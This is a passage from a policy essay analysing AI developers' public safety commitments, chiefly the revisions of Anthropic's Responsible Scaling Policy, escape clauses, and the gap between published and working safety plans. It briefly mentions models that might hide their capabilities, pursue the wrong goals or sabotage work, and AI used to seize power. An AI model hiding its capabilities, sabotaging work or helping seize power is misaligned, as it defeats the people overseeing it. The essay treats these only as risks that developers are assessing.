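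Outsiders can also improve a plan that they can read. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, complained that nobody had publicly worked through rival proposals in comparable detail, which makes it harder to find their hidden problems and contradictions. Kokotajlo's group published its plan knowing that politicians might ignore it, and Kokotajlo told Axios it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good". Astral Codex Ten added an argument, borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman, that governments in a crisis turn to whatever plausible plan is already available.

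None of this shows that any AI company has a secret plan to dominate the others. In 2022 Critch wrote that no successful lab was aiming to carry out a pivotal act, at least on its own. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading companies know they could end up with enormous power and carry on because they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals, but calls this a guess. A company that has never said what it would do with a decisive lead may not have decided.

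A developer that keeps its plan private could still say what it would refuse to do. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Other developers could publish similar limits on their own conduct, such as a promise never to use AI to disable a competitor's systems. That would reassure rivals without revealing much about the rest of the plan, although a company that secretly intended a pivotal act could make the same promise.

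## Why changing a public safety commitment is costly

A company that publishes a promise about its own conduct may later want to change it. For example, a company that promised to pause when its models became too dangerous may reach that point and decide that pausing would only help a more reckless rival. It then has to either keep a promise it believes is harmful or break it and lose the trust of people who relied on it. A company that expects this has a reason to promise less or to keep its plan private.

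Economists have studied the costs of changing public commitments since the 1970s, mostly for governments and central banks. The best example in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In 2023 Anthropic published a promise to pause, which it withdrew in 2026, and it then argued publicly with its critics about whether it had broken its word.

### When a promise stops being worth keeping

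In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can end up worse off by choosing the best policy at each moment than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But if people build houses anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them, so it builds the dams. People can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

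Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it was the best one to make but keeping it is no longer the best choice when it falls due.

A promise to pause has the same problem. The developer gets many of the benefits early, when safety-minded researchers agree to work there and critics and legislators give it some credit. The sacrifice comes later, when it has a valuable new model that it has promised not to release. By then the researchers have joined, so releasing the model looks better to the developer than keeping the promise. If everyone expected this from the start, they would have no reason to believe the promise.

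An unbreakable rule would solve this, but it would also apply in situations that nobody foresaw. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann models a compromise. A government hands control of interest rates to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can overrule the banker at a cost, which is a kind of escape clause. If the cost is about right, the government leaves the banker alone in ordinary times and would step in only after a large shock. The banker knows this and gives way after large shocks.

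The same reasoning applies to a promise to pause. Suppose a developer has promised to pause whenever it can't meet its own safety standard. When that happens, there is an 80% chance that conditions are calm and a 20% chance of a shock, such as a careless rival being about to take the lead.

Society loses nothing if the developer keeps its promise in calm times, but loses 4 if the developer keeps it after a shock, because the careless rival gets ahead. If the developer breaks the promise, society loses 1 from the extra risk, plus a penalty *c* for lost trust, staff resignations and months of argument. The developer gains 1 by breaking the promise in calm times and 4 after a shock, so it breaks the promise whenever its gain exceeds *c*.

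| Penalty (*c*) | When the developer breaks its promise | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 1 |
| 0.5 | Always | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 1.5 | Only after a shock | 20% × (1 + 1.5) = 0.5 |
| More than 4 | Never | 20% × 4 = 0.8 |

The penalty for revising a promise can therefore be too low or too high. A penalty of 0.5 is the worst of the four, because it does damage without changing what the developer does. A penalty above 4 is better than none, but it forces the developer to keep its promise even when that hurts everyone. The best penalty is just above 1, which reduces the expected loss to about 0.4.

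An advantage of this arrangement is that nobody has to check whether a shock has really happened, because the developer shows that it has by accepting the penalty. But this only works if the developer gains more from breaking its promise after a shock than in calm times. Suppose it is about to sell shares and would gain 5 from a release in calm times. Any penalty low enough to let it respond to a shock would then also let it break its promise for money. This seems like a serious problem in AI, where a better model is worth a lot whether or not a rival is being reckless.

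The penalty an AI company faces for changing a public safety commitment depends on how angry employees, journalists and outside researchers get. Nobody chooses this penalty, and the company may find it hard to predict when it writes the commitment.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't keep up with the safeguards for the next level. A footnote added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

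The promise always had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the clause. The clause's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it.

That same month, METR had suggested a broader escape clause, which Karnofsky reprints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It would let a developer keep going if other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

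In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) as version 2.0, which opened by calling the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also said it believed the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

But version 2.0 widened the escape clause a lot. Anthropic no longer needed an emergency or a bad actor to invoke it. Williams and Freund explain that the company could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models.

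Anthropic loosened some smaller promises at the same time. It went from testing its models every three months to every six. Anthropic's page of RSP updates still lists the shortfalls it admitted to in 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). These include a set of tests that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe.

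Two revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic had made this promise in 2023 to answer the objection that nobody could write rules for systems that didn't exist yet. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by any sophisticated insider. Previously it had excluded only some insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level didn't depend much on theft by insiders, which may be right. But it made the change in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 protections into effect, as a company might if it wanted to weaken a standard just before having to meet it.

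Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, although Karnofsky had started pushing for a different kind of policy in February of that year.

Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

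Version 3.0 kept two narrower promises to delay, both about models that could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

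Neither promise covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic seems to expect. The company also moved its goal of stopping leading state-backed thieves from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if its competitors are careful or far behind.

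Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, compared with three times in the 29 months before version 3.0. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought that was right, and version 3.2 gave an oversight body more say over outside reviews. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under this version, AI tools that make research much faster than it would otherwise be don't cross the threshold if other causes slow research enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and that steady progress may continue at the same pace. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

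Anthropic described several of these changes as clarifications, and some clearly were. But few people are likely to compare five versions of a long document line by line, so a company that revises its policy often may face very little criticism for a small change, even one that matters.

### Karnofsky's case for withdrawing the promise

Karnofsky's most important argument is that the old promise made it harder to assess risks honestly. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required security that could stop state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought their models might well cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

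The people assessing the models therefore knew that one possible answer could badly damage the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic's announcements show some sign of this strain. On 10 February 2026, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. But it added that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the decision involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

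This fits Karnofsky's account, but it also fits the critics' view that Anthropic drops its rules when they are about to apply. The stakes were lower than for the upper thresholds, because crossing this one required a written argument about the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, rather than a pause. Anthropic had published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway.

Karnofsky's argument adds a third option to the example above. Besides keeping its promise or breaking it openly, the developer can break it quietly by declaring that the model isn't dangerous enough for the promise to apply. Suppose the developer then loses only 0.5, because people probably won't find out, but society loses 2, because nobody knows to prepare. With a penalty of 1.5 for breaking the promise openly, the developer would always misreport. Society's expected loss would be 2, twice what it would be if the developer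 had promised nothing.

A penalty for openly revising a promise helps only if the penalty for misreporting is larger. If critics treat an honest revision as harshly as a hidden violation, they make the hidden violation more attractive.

Karnofsky would probably also object that keeping the old promise did harm even in calm times, because he thought it pulled staff away from more useful safety work every day. If the loss to society in calm times was 0.3, an unbreakable promise would have an expected loss of 80% × 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.04, slightly worse than no promise. But with an escape clause that imposed a loss of 1.5 when used, the expected loss would be 80% × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.74, still better than no promise. On these numbers, his objection is a good reason to make a promise easier to revise, but not to drop it.

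His other main argument is that a high penalty for breaking promises may mostly lead companies to make fewer of them in their first policies. Karnofsky had always thought of the original RSP as a first version that Anthropic would improve. He says that if he had known people would see any loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design. Other companies can learn the same lesson from watching Anthropic.

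Leaving promises out of a safety plan would be a loss if the promises were good ones. But Karnofsky says he believed from the start that protecting models from state-backed thieves was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought it was good to agree that such protection was desirable and then "figure something out" later. A more cautious first draft might have omitted that promise and misled fewer people.

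Anthropic could have kept the old policy and waited until it had to use the escape clause. Karnofsky thought this would have been defensible, but he worried that nobody would react with alarm, and that other companies would conclude that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought a change at the last moment would look much worse than one in advance.

He didn't accept that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked. The revision took about a year of work, and he wanted future revisions to be somewhat easier, though not effortless.

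### The people who had relied on it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He wrote that they said this when he asked whether Anthropic was breaking an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. They told him that the RSP, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

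Most of those conversations were private, but Habryka also pointed to a public one. Someone had complained that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing, and called the complaint lazy.

After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy drew clear lines, and hadn't claimed that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later, and then shares them. The clear wording of the old policy wouldn't reassure those users much.

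Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thought Habryka had taken that exchange out of context but agreed with his broader point. In a reply that Zvi reprints, Thomas said that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. Habryka said that Karnofsky had been consistent about the policy all along.

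Habryka also described a harm that the penalty in the example leaves out. He had often warned people that China could steal the weights of any powerful model an American company built. Some replied that Anthropic had committed to stopping such thefts, so stopping them must be possible. If he is right, people planned their own work around a promise Anthropic had little chance of keeping. That harm began long before Anthropic withdrew the promise, and an earlier revision would have reduced it.

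Even so, Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called obviously unworkable. But he also thought people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promises.

Zvi took a similar view. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old policy, which he considered more honest than breaking it silently later. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He proposed that Anthropic say it is "intending" to do things instead of "committed" to them.

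Zvi also identified a difference between the old escape clause and the new policy. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a threshold first, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can do so even if it reaches the threshold first, unless its lead is large or all its competitors are careful. That makes it hard to describe version 3.0 as just a clearer statement of the old exception.

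Karnofsky complained that people treated the policy as a hard commitment. Zvi answered that public anger was the only thing enforcing the policy. In the example's terms, Karnofsky wants a lower *c*, while Zvi thinks that if *c* falls too far, Anthropic's new promises will mean nothing.

They also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic broke its promise in calm times or after a shock. Anthropic's explanation suggests calm times, since it said the situation it feared hadn't arisen. Karnofsky wrote that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws, and that neither a sudden increase in danger nor fresh bad news about regulation had prompted the change. If the old promise was badly designed, revising it early was better than waiting for an emergency. But if it was a good promise that had become hard to keep, a penalty should prevent this kind of revision.

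Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought the escape clause had always made the promise conditional.

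They compared three things Anthropic could have done. If it had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the danger from everyone else's, even if they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks.

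They supported the change with reservations. They thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed that no company could solve the problem alone. They also wanted it to make more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do next.

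### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

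The table compares this with the other clauses.

| Policy | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Other developers pose unacceptable risks, and nothing else has worked | Tell staff, the board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult the government, and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
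| Anthropic, version 2.0 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay safer than that developer |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than version 2.0 of Anthropic's because it requires OpenAI to wait until a rival has acted and to keep its safeguards above a minimum level. But that level depends on the other developer and might be very low. Zvi made a similar objection when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that the company would do at least as well as its competitors if all of them were behaving responsibly. Zvi wrote that being as careful as the least careful major rival is no comfort.

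Another weakness is that the condition may be easy to meet. Many companies build AI models, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI's condition is met as soon as one of them releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and it may stay met permanently because nobody can recall downloaded copies. In the example, a shock happened 20% of the time. If shocks happen nearly all the time, an escape clause that applies after every shock is hardly different from no promise.

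The test about overall risk also leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. If several companies each reason that their own model adds little to the risk others have already created, they can all relax their safeguards, even though the total risk rises a great deal. METR's suggestion handles this better, because under it a developer can't call its own work safe by pointing to the danger from other developers.

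An escape clause can also fail because the company has an easier way out. Anthropic never used the escape clause in version 2.0 of its policy. It rewrote the policy instead, which required the board's approval and publication of the new version with a list of changes. If rewriting a promise is easier than using its escape clause, a company will normally rewrite it, however demanding the clause is.

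### Whether to publish less, promise less or set terms for revision

In the dispute over the RSP, people were angry because Anthropic had withdrawn a promise, not because it had told them too much, so the dispute isn't a strong argument for publishing less. A company can describe its security, its research and its best guess about future safeguards without promising that any of it will stay the same.

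A company has to make clear which statements in its safety plan are promises and which are goals or predictions. Version 1.0 combined a proposal for the whole industry with a plan for one company, and Karnofsky admits that people could easily read it as a firm promise to pause alone. A company could avoid this by labelling each statement and by correcting employees who describe a goal as a promise.

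A better argument for promising less, at least about the distant future, is that Anthropic could make good promises about safeguards it knew how to build, but not about stopping the world's best spies with methods nobody had developed. A company could give each promise an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and then renew or replace it. Replacing an expired promise wouldn't count as breaking it, so the company could make each promise more ambitious.

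But if a company only sets goals, its rivals and the government can't plan around them, because the company may drop them. Zvi doubts that the embarrassment of missing a goal will be enough to make a company do expensive work. Some promises, such as a promise to pause if competitors do the same, are only useful if other people can rely on them.

For those promises, the best answer is probably to publish the terms of revision at the same time as the promise. The terms could include:

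- **Notice.** The company announces any weaker rule at least 90 days before it takes effect. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect.
- **A freeze.** The company can't change a threshold, or the safeguards that go with it, while it is deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold. This might have prevented the change to the security standard in May 2025.
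- **An emergency exception.** The company can skip the notice period if it states publicly, as METR suggested, that its own work is no longer safe.
- **A list of losses.** Each new version states which promises the company has weakened, separately from any clarifications.

These terms would make it easy to revise a promise when the company sees a problem early, and hard when the promise is about to cost it money. They would also apply to rewriting the policy, so the company couldn't use a rewrite to avoid the escape clause. A company could still rewrite the terms themselves, but it would be harder to call that a clarification.

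California's SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives the public an explanation but no advance warning. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has written a separate framework to meet its legal duties, so the requirement may not apply to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

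A company should also say from the beginning if a promise depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic does this in version 3.0 but concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions have been met. It will find out only if competitors publish evidence about their safeguards or let someone Anthropic trusts check them. If every company keeps that evidence private, a promise to be as careful as the others will rarely require any company to act.

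## Safety documents written for outsiders rather than for decisions

A company can publish a safety plan, keep every promise in it, and still have staff who never open it. Publishing the plan can contribute to this, because a document with many outside readers has to serve purposes that a working plan doesn't.

Suppose a team at an AI company writes: "We can't yet tell whether the model is hiding what it can do. Maria's group has until March to find a test, and if it fails we delay the release." Before the company publishes this, its lawyers change "we delay" to "we will consider appropriate measures" because the vaguer wording is harder to sue over. The communications staff describe Maria's problem as an active area of research. The people who deal with regulators add two pages showing that the plan meets the law. Maria's group still needs the deadline, so it keeps the old version in an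 internal file.

Once a company keeps separate internal and public safety plans, it updates the internal one when the work changes and the public one when a law changes or a critic complains. Outsiders then hold the company to a document that doesn't guide its decisions, even though nobody has lied.

### Why organisations keep two versions

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their policies and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Having them makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it get money and avoid criticism. But following them strictly can get in the way of the work, so organisations often resort to "decoupling", keeping the formal procedure for outsiders to see while staff do the work some other way. They also avoid close inspection, which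 might reveal the difference.

One of their examples is a company that hires economists to analyse its plans. Even if nobody believes the analysis, it makes the plans look sound to investors. If the plans fail, the managers can show that they followed a sensible procedure. An AI company could use a published risk assessment in the same way after an accident.

Decoupling isn't always bad. Outsiders sometimes make pointless or contradictory demands, and staff may do better work by ignoring them. With a safety plan, though, outsiders can't tell whether staff are ignoring a pointless rule or an important one.

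### The oil spill plan for Prince William Sound

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that the planners had little or no experience of, such as evacuating American cities before a nuclear war. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called many of them "fantasy documents". They depended on untested assumptions and mainly served to convince people that experts had the danger under control. Planners often made an unfamiliar disaster look manageable by comparing it to a familiar one, such as a hurricane. Clarke didn't think the planners were usually lying, and many seem to have believed their own plans.

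One of his cases was the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Alyeska, a company owned by several oil producers, ran the terminal where tankers loaded. Its plan, which the state had approved, included a response to a spill of 8.4 million gallons, though Alyeska called a spill that large highly unlikely. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled about 11 million gallons. Alyeska had planned to get equipment to a spill within about five hours, but its response barge was damaged and unloaded, and took about 14 hours to arrive.

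Alyeska had disbanded its full-time spill team in the early 1980s, and a state official in Valdez had warned his superiors that the company's readiness was getting worse. Somebody who read only the plan wouldn't have known this.

Clarke also argued that the plan probably would have failed even with the barge ready and a full crew, because nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a very large spill in open water. The plan assumed that methods much like those Alyeska had used on small spills would work on an enormous one.

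A plan for superintelligence has the same weakness if it assumes that safeguards tested on today's models will work on far more capable ones. A developer can reduce the problem by saying which safeguards it has tested, on which models, and where it is guessing.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel touching a very hot pipe. The RAF already had a safety case for its Nimrods, and the people who prepared it were supposed to find dangers like this one.

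In his *Nimrod Review* of October 2009, the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

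Several signs were there to read before the crash:

- BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave found that it hadn't given its customer those figures at the handover meeting.
- QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports.
- The safety case rated fuel leaks as "improbable", meaning once or twice in the life of the whole fleet. The RAF's own inquiry into the crash found that the fleet had dozens of leaks a year.

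An official could have noticed these problems without understanding the aircraft's fuel system, by counting the open hazards, asking QinetiQ what it had read, or comparing the rating with the maintenance records.

The Nimrod safety case was written for a small official readership rather than the public, and that readership and a deadline were enough to turn it into a paper exercise. So an AI company can't expect to prevent the same problem just by keeping its safety plan private, and fewer people will be able to notice the problem in a private plan.

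Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases whose authors set out to prove that an aircraft was safe instead of finding out whether it was. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the aircraft contribute. Holden Karnofsky draws a similar distinction in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that a safety case presumes the developer has met a standard, whereas Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to describe the current risk, whatever it is.

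### Anthropic's separate framework for the law

Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI company with parallel safety documents. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

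Anthropic said it would use the new framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It would keep the RSP as its voluntary policy, describing what it considered best practice even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement which document staff should follow if the two conflict.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised this arrangement in October 2026. He called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment (the company's own use of its models). Dario Amodei replied at length. According to Zvi's summary, he defended both the framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

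That is a reasonable defence of having a voluntary policy that goes further than the law. A company can be fined for breaking its legal framework, so it has good reason to include only what it is sure it can do. If it had to put everything in one legally binding document, it might drop its more ambitious goals. But the law then covers only the commitments the company chooses to put in its legal framework. When Anthropic published its framework, it said SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it withdrew its promise to pause. It did so openly, but the promise was in the RSP, which the law may not cover.

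The legal text is broader than the RSP in some areas, as it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explanation. Someone who read only the RSP, supposedly the more ambitious document, could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no policy on those risks.

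In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models released commercially. He now wants them to cover internal training and use as well, and Anthropic has begun doing such assessments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Amodei also proposed that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days. Asking for more than the company does alone isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a law would slow its competitors too, but the proposal doesn't describe how Anthropic works.

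### Frameworks without probabilities

If companies used their frameworks to decide whether a model was safe enough, they would need some idea of how likely their safeguards were to fail. In April 2025, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and criticized all five for having no process to estimate this. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about superintelligence, though they spoke only for themselves.

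They wanted each company to estimate the chance that it would:

- fail to anticipate a dangerous capability
- fail to detect one that a model had
- be unable to provide adequate protection.

The company should then estimate the remaining risk and say how much it would accept. None of the five did. Collman and colleagues allowed that the framework could leave out the numbers and instead describe how the company would produce and update them.

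They also objected to how the companies worded their claims. For example, Anthropic wrote that one of its safety standards "is appropriate for all of our current models", when it could only say it believed this. Anthropic also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that not understanding a risk is no reason to treat it as small.

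They suspected that companies avoid honest totals because the totals would scare off investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist. Nobody knows how to calculate these totals, which could also explain why they are missing.

The critique is also partly out of date. That same month, OpenAI replaced the framework the critique reviewed, and Anthropic now has to estimate the remaining risk in its risk reports. The estimate can be in words, though. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic described the risk as very low but not completely negligible.

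Clarke's work suggests an objection to asking for numbers. A company that puts the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 0.3% may just be making a guess look scientific. Collman and colleagues expected people to dispute the numbers and saw those disputes as much of the reason to publish them.

The Nimrod case supports them. Because "improbable" had a definition, investigators could compare the estimate with the leak records and show that it was wrong, which they couldn't have done with an undefined word like "low". A made-up number is still dangerous if people trust it, so the company should also publish the reasoning behind it and what would change its mind.

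### When one document has several jobs

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he thought the old RSP was trying to do three jobs at once. It recommended what the whole industry should do, set out how Anthropic would publicly assess risk, and was supposed to be a forcing function, a goal that makes a company do work it would otherwise put off. The new version splits these jobs among separate documents, which are a list of recommendations for the industry, the risk reports and the roadmap.

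The old version was hard to use for setting priorities because Anthropic's own staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought its ASL-3 security standard required the company to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it didn't. Karnofsky believed that the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the looser one even without some of the security measures it worked hardest on.

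Anthropic could have published the roadmap and kept the old RSP, but Karnofsky called having two incompatible plans "a recipe for dysfunction". The company would have had to tell its staff very clearly to follow the roadmap in their daily work instead of the RSP's safeguards. That would have deliberately decoupled the RSP from the company's decisions, and Karnofsky deserves some credit for arguing against it.

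He doesn't claim that splitting the documents solved the problem of writing for different audiences. Before the release, people kept warning him that one group or another would get the wrong message, and he thought any approach would have misled somebody. So he wrote a long essay for the most interested readers and didn't expect others to read it.

Publishing a document can also make staff take it more seriously. According to Karnofsky, when people at Anthropic proposed changing some of its safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

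Separate documents can be honest if the company says whom each one is for, which decisions it governs and which one wins if they disagree, but these labels don't settle everything. Zvi accepted that what Anthropic will do can differ from what it wants everyone to do. But he thought it should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do, and he complained that version 3.0 contained no commitments. Williams and Freund found some, such as keeping the current protections against chemical and biological weapons. If careful readers disagree about whether the document contains commitments, Anthropic could mark them more clearly.

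### Signs that staff use a document

An outsider can look for signs that people inside the company use a published document.

| What to look for | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An owner | A named person who can delay a release and has to answer for missed goals | A committee that "oversees" safety |
| Dates | A deadline before the decision that depends on the work | "In the coming months" |
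| A budget | The number of staff or amount of computing power | "Safety is a priority" |
| Admitted failures | The missed goal, why the company missed it and what changed | A list of successes |
| Decisions that cite it | A delayed release or refused request, with the rule that caused it | A press release that repeats the policy |

Anthropic does fairly well at checking whether it follows its own procedures. Williams and Freund describe a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and an outside reviewer who checks every year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can find missed steps, but a company can still make a bad decision while following every procedure.

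The company does worse on budgets, since version 3.0 of the RSP left out the minimum staffing that Williams and Freund wanted for its roadmap goals. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. These numbers are better evidence than a general promise, but it would be more useful to know which goals the employees are working on and for how long.

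Admitting a failure is less useful if the admission is hard to find. Anthropic's list of policy versions didn't highlight that the company had dropped a promise about defining its ASL-4 standard, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The change did appear in a marked-up document linked from that page, but most readers won't open a file like that, though lawyers and determined critics will.

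In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, written before he led the rewriting of the RSP, Karnofsky (2024) suggested judging companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Frequent revision is weak evidence, since a company can revise a policy often to weaken it. The list of open questions is more useful because, if Maria's problem was on it last year, readers can check whether she has solved it, whether it is still there, or whether it has disappeared without explanation.

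Someone also has to act on a list, as the Nimrod's open hazards show. Collman and colleagues describe an oil industry practice that AI companies could copy. Once a company has formally documented a risk, it either makes a plan to reduce the risk or has a manager explicitly accept it.

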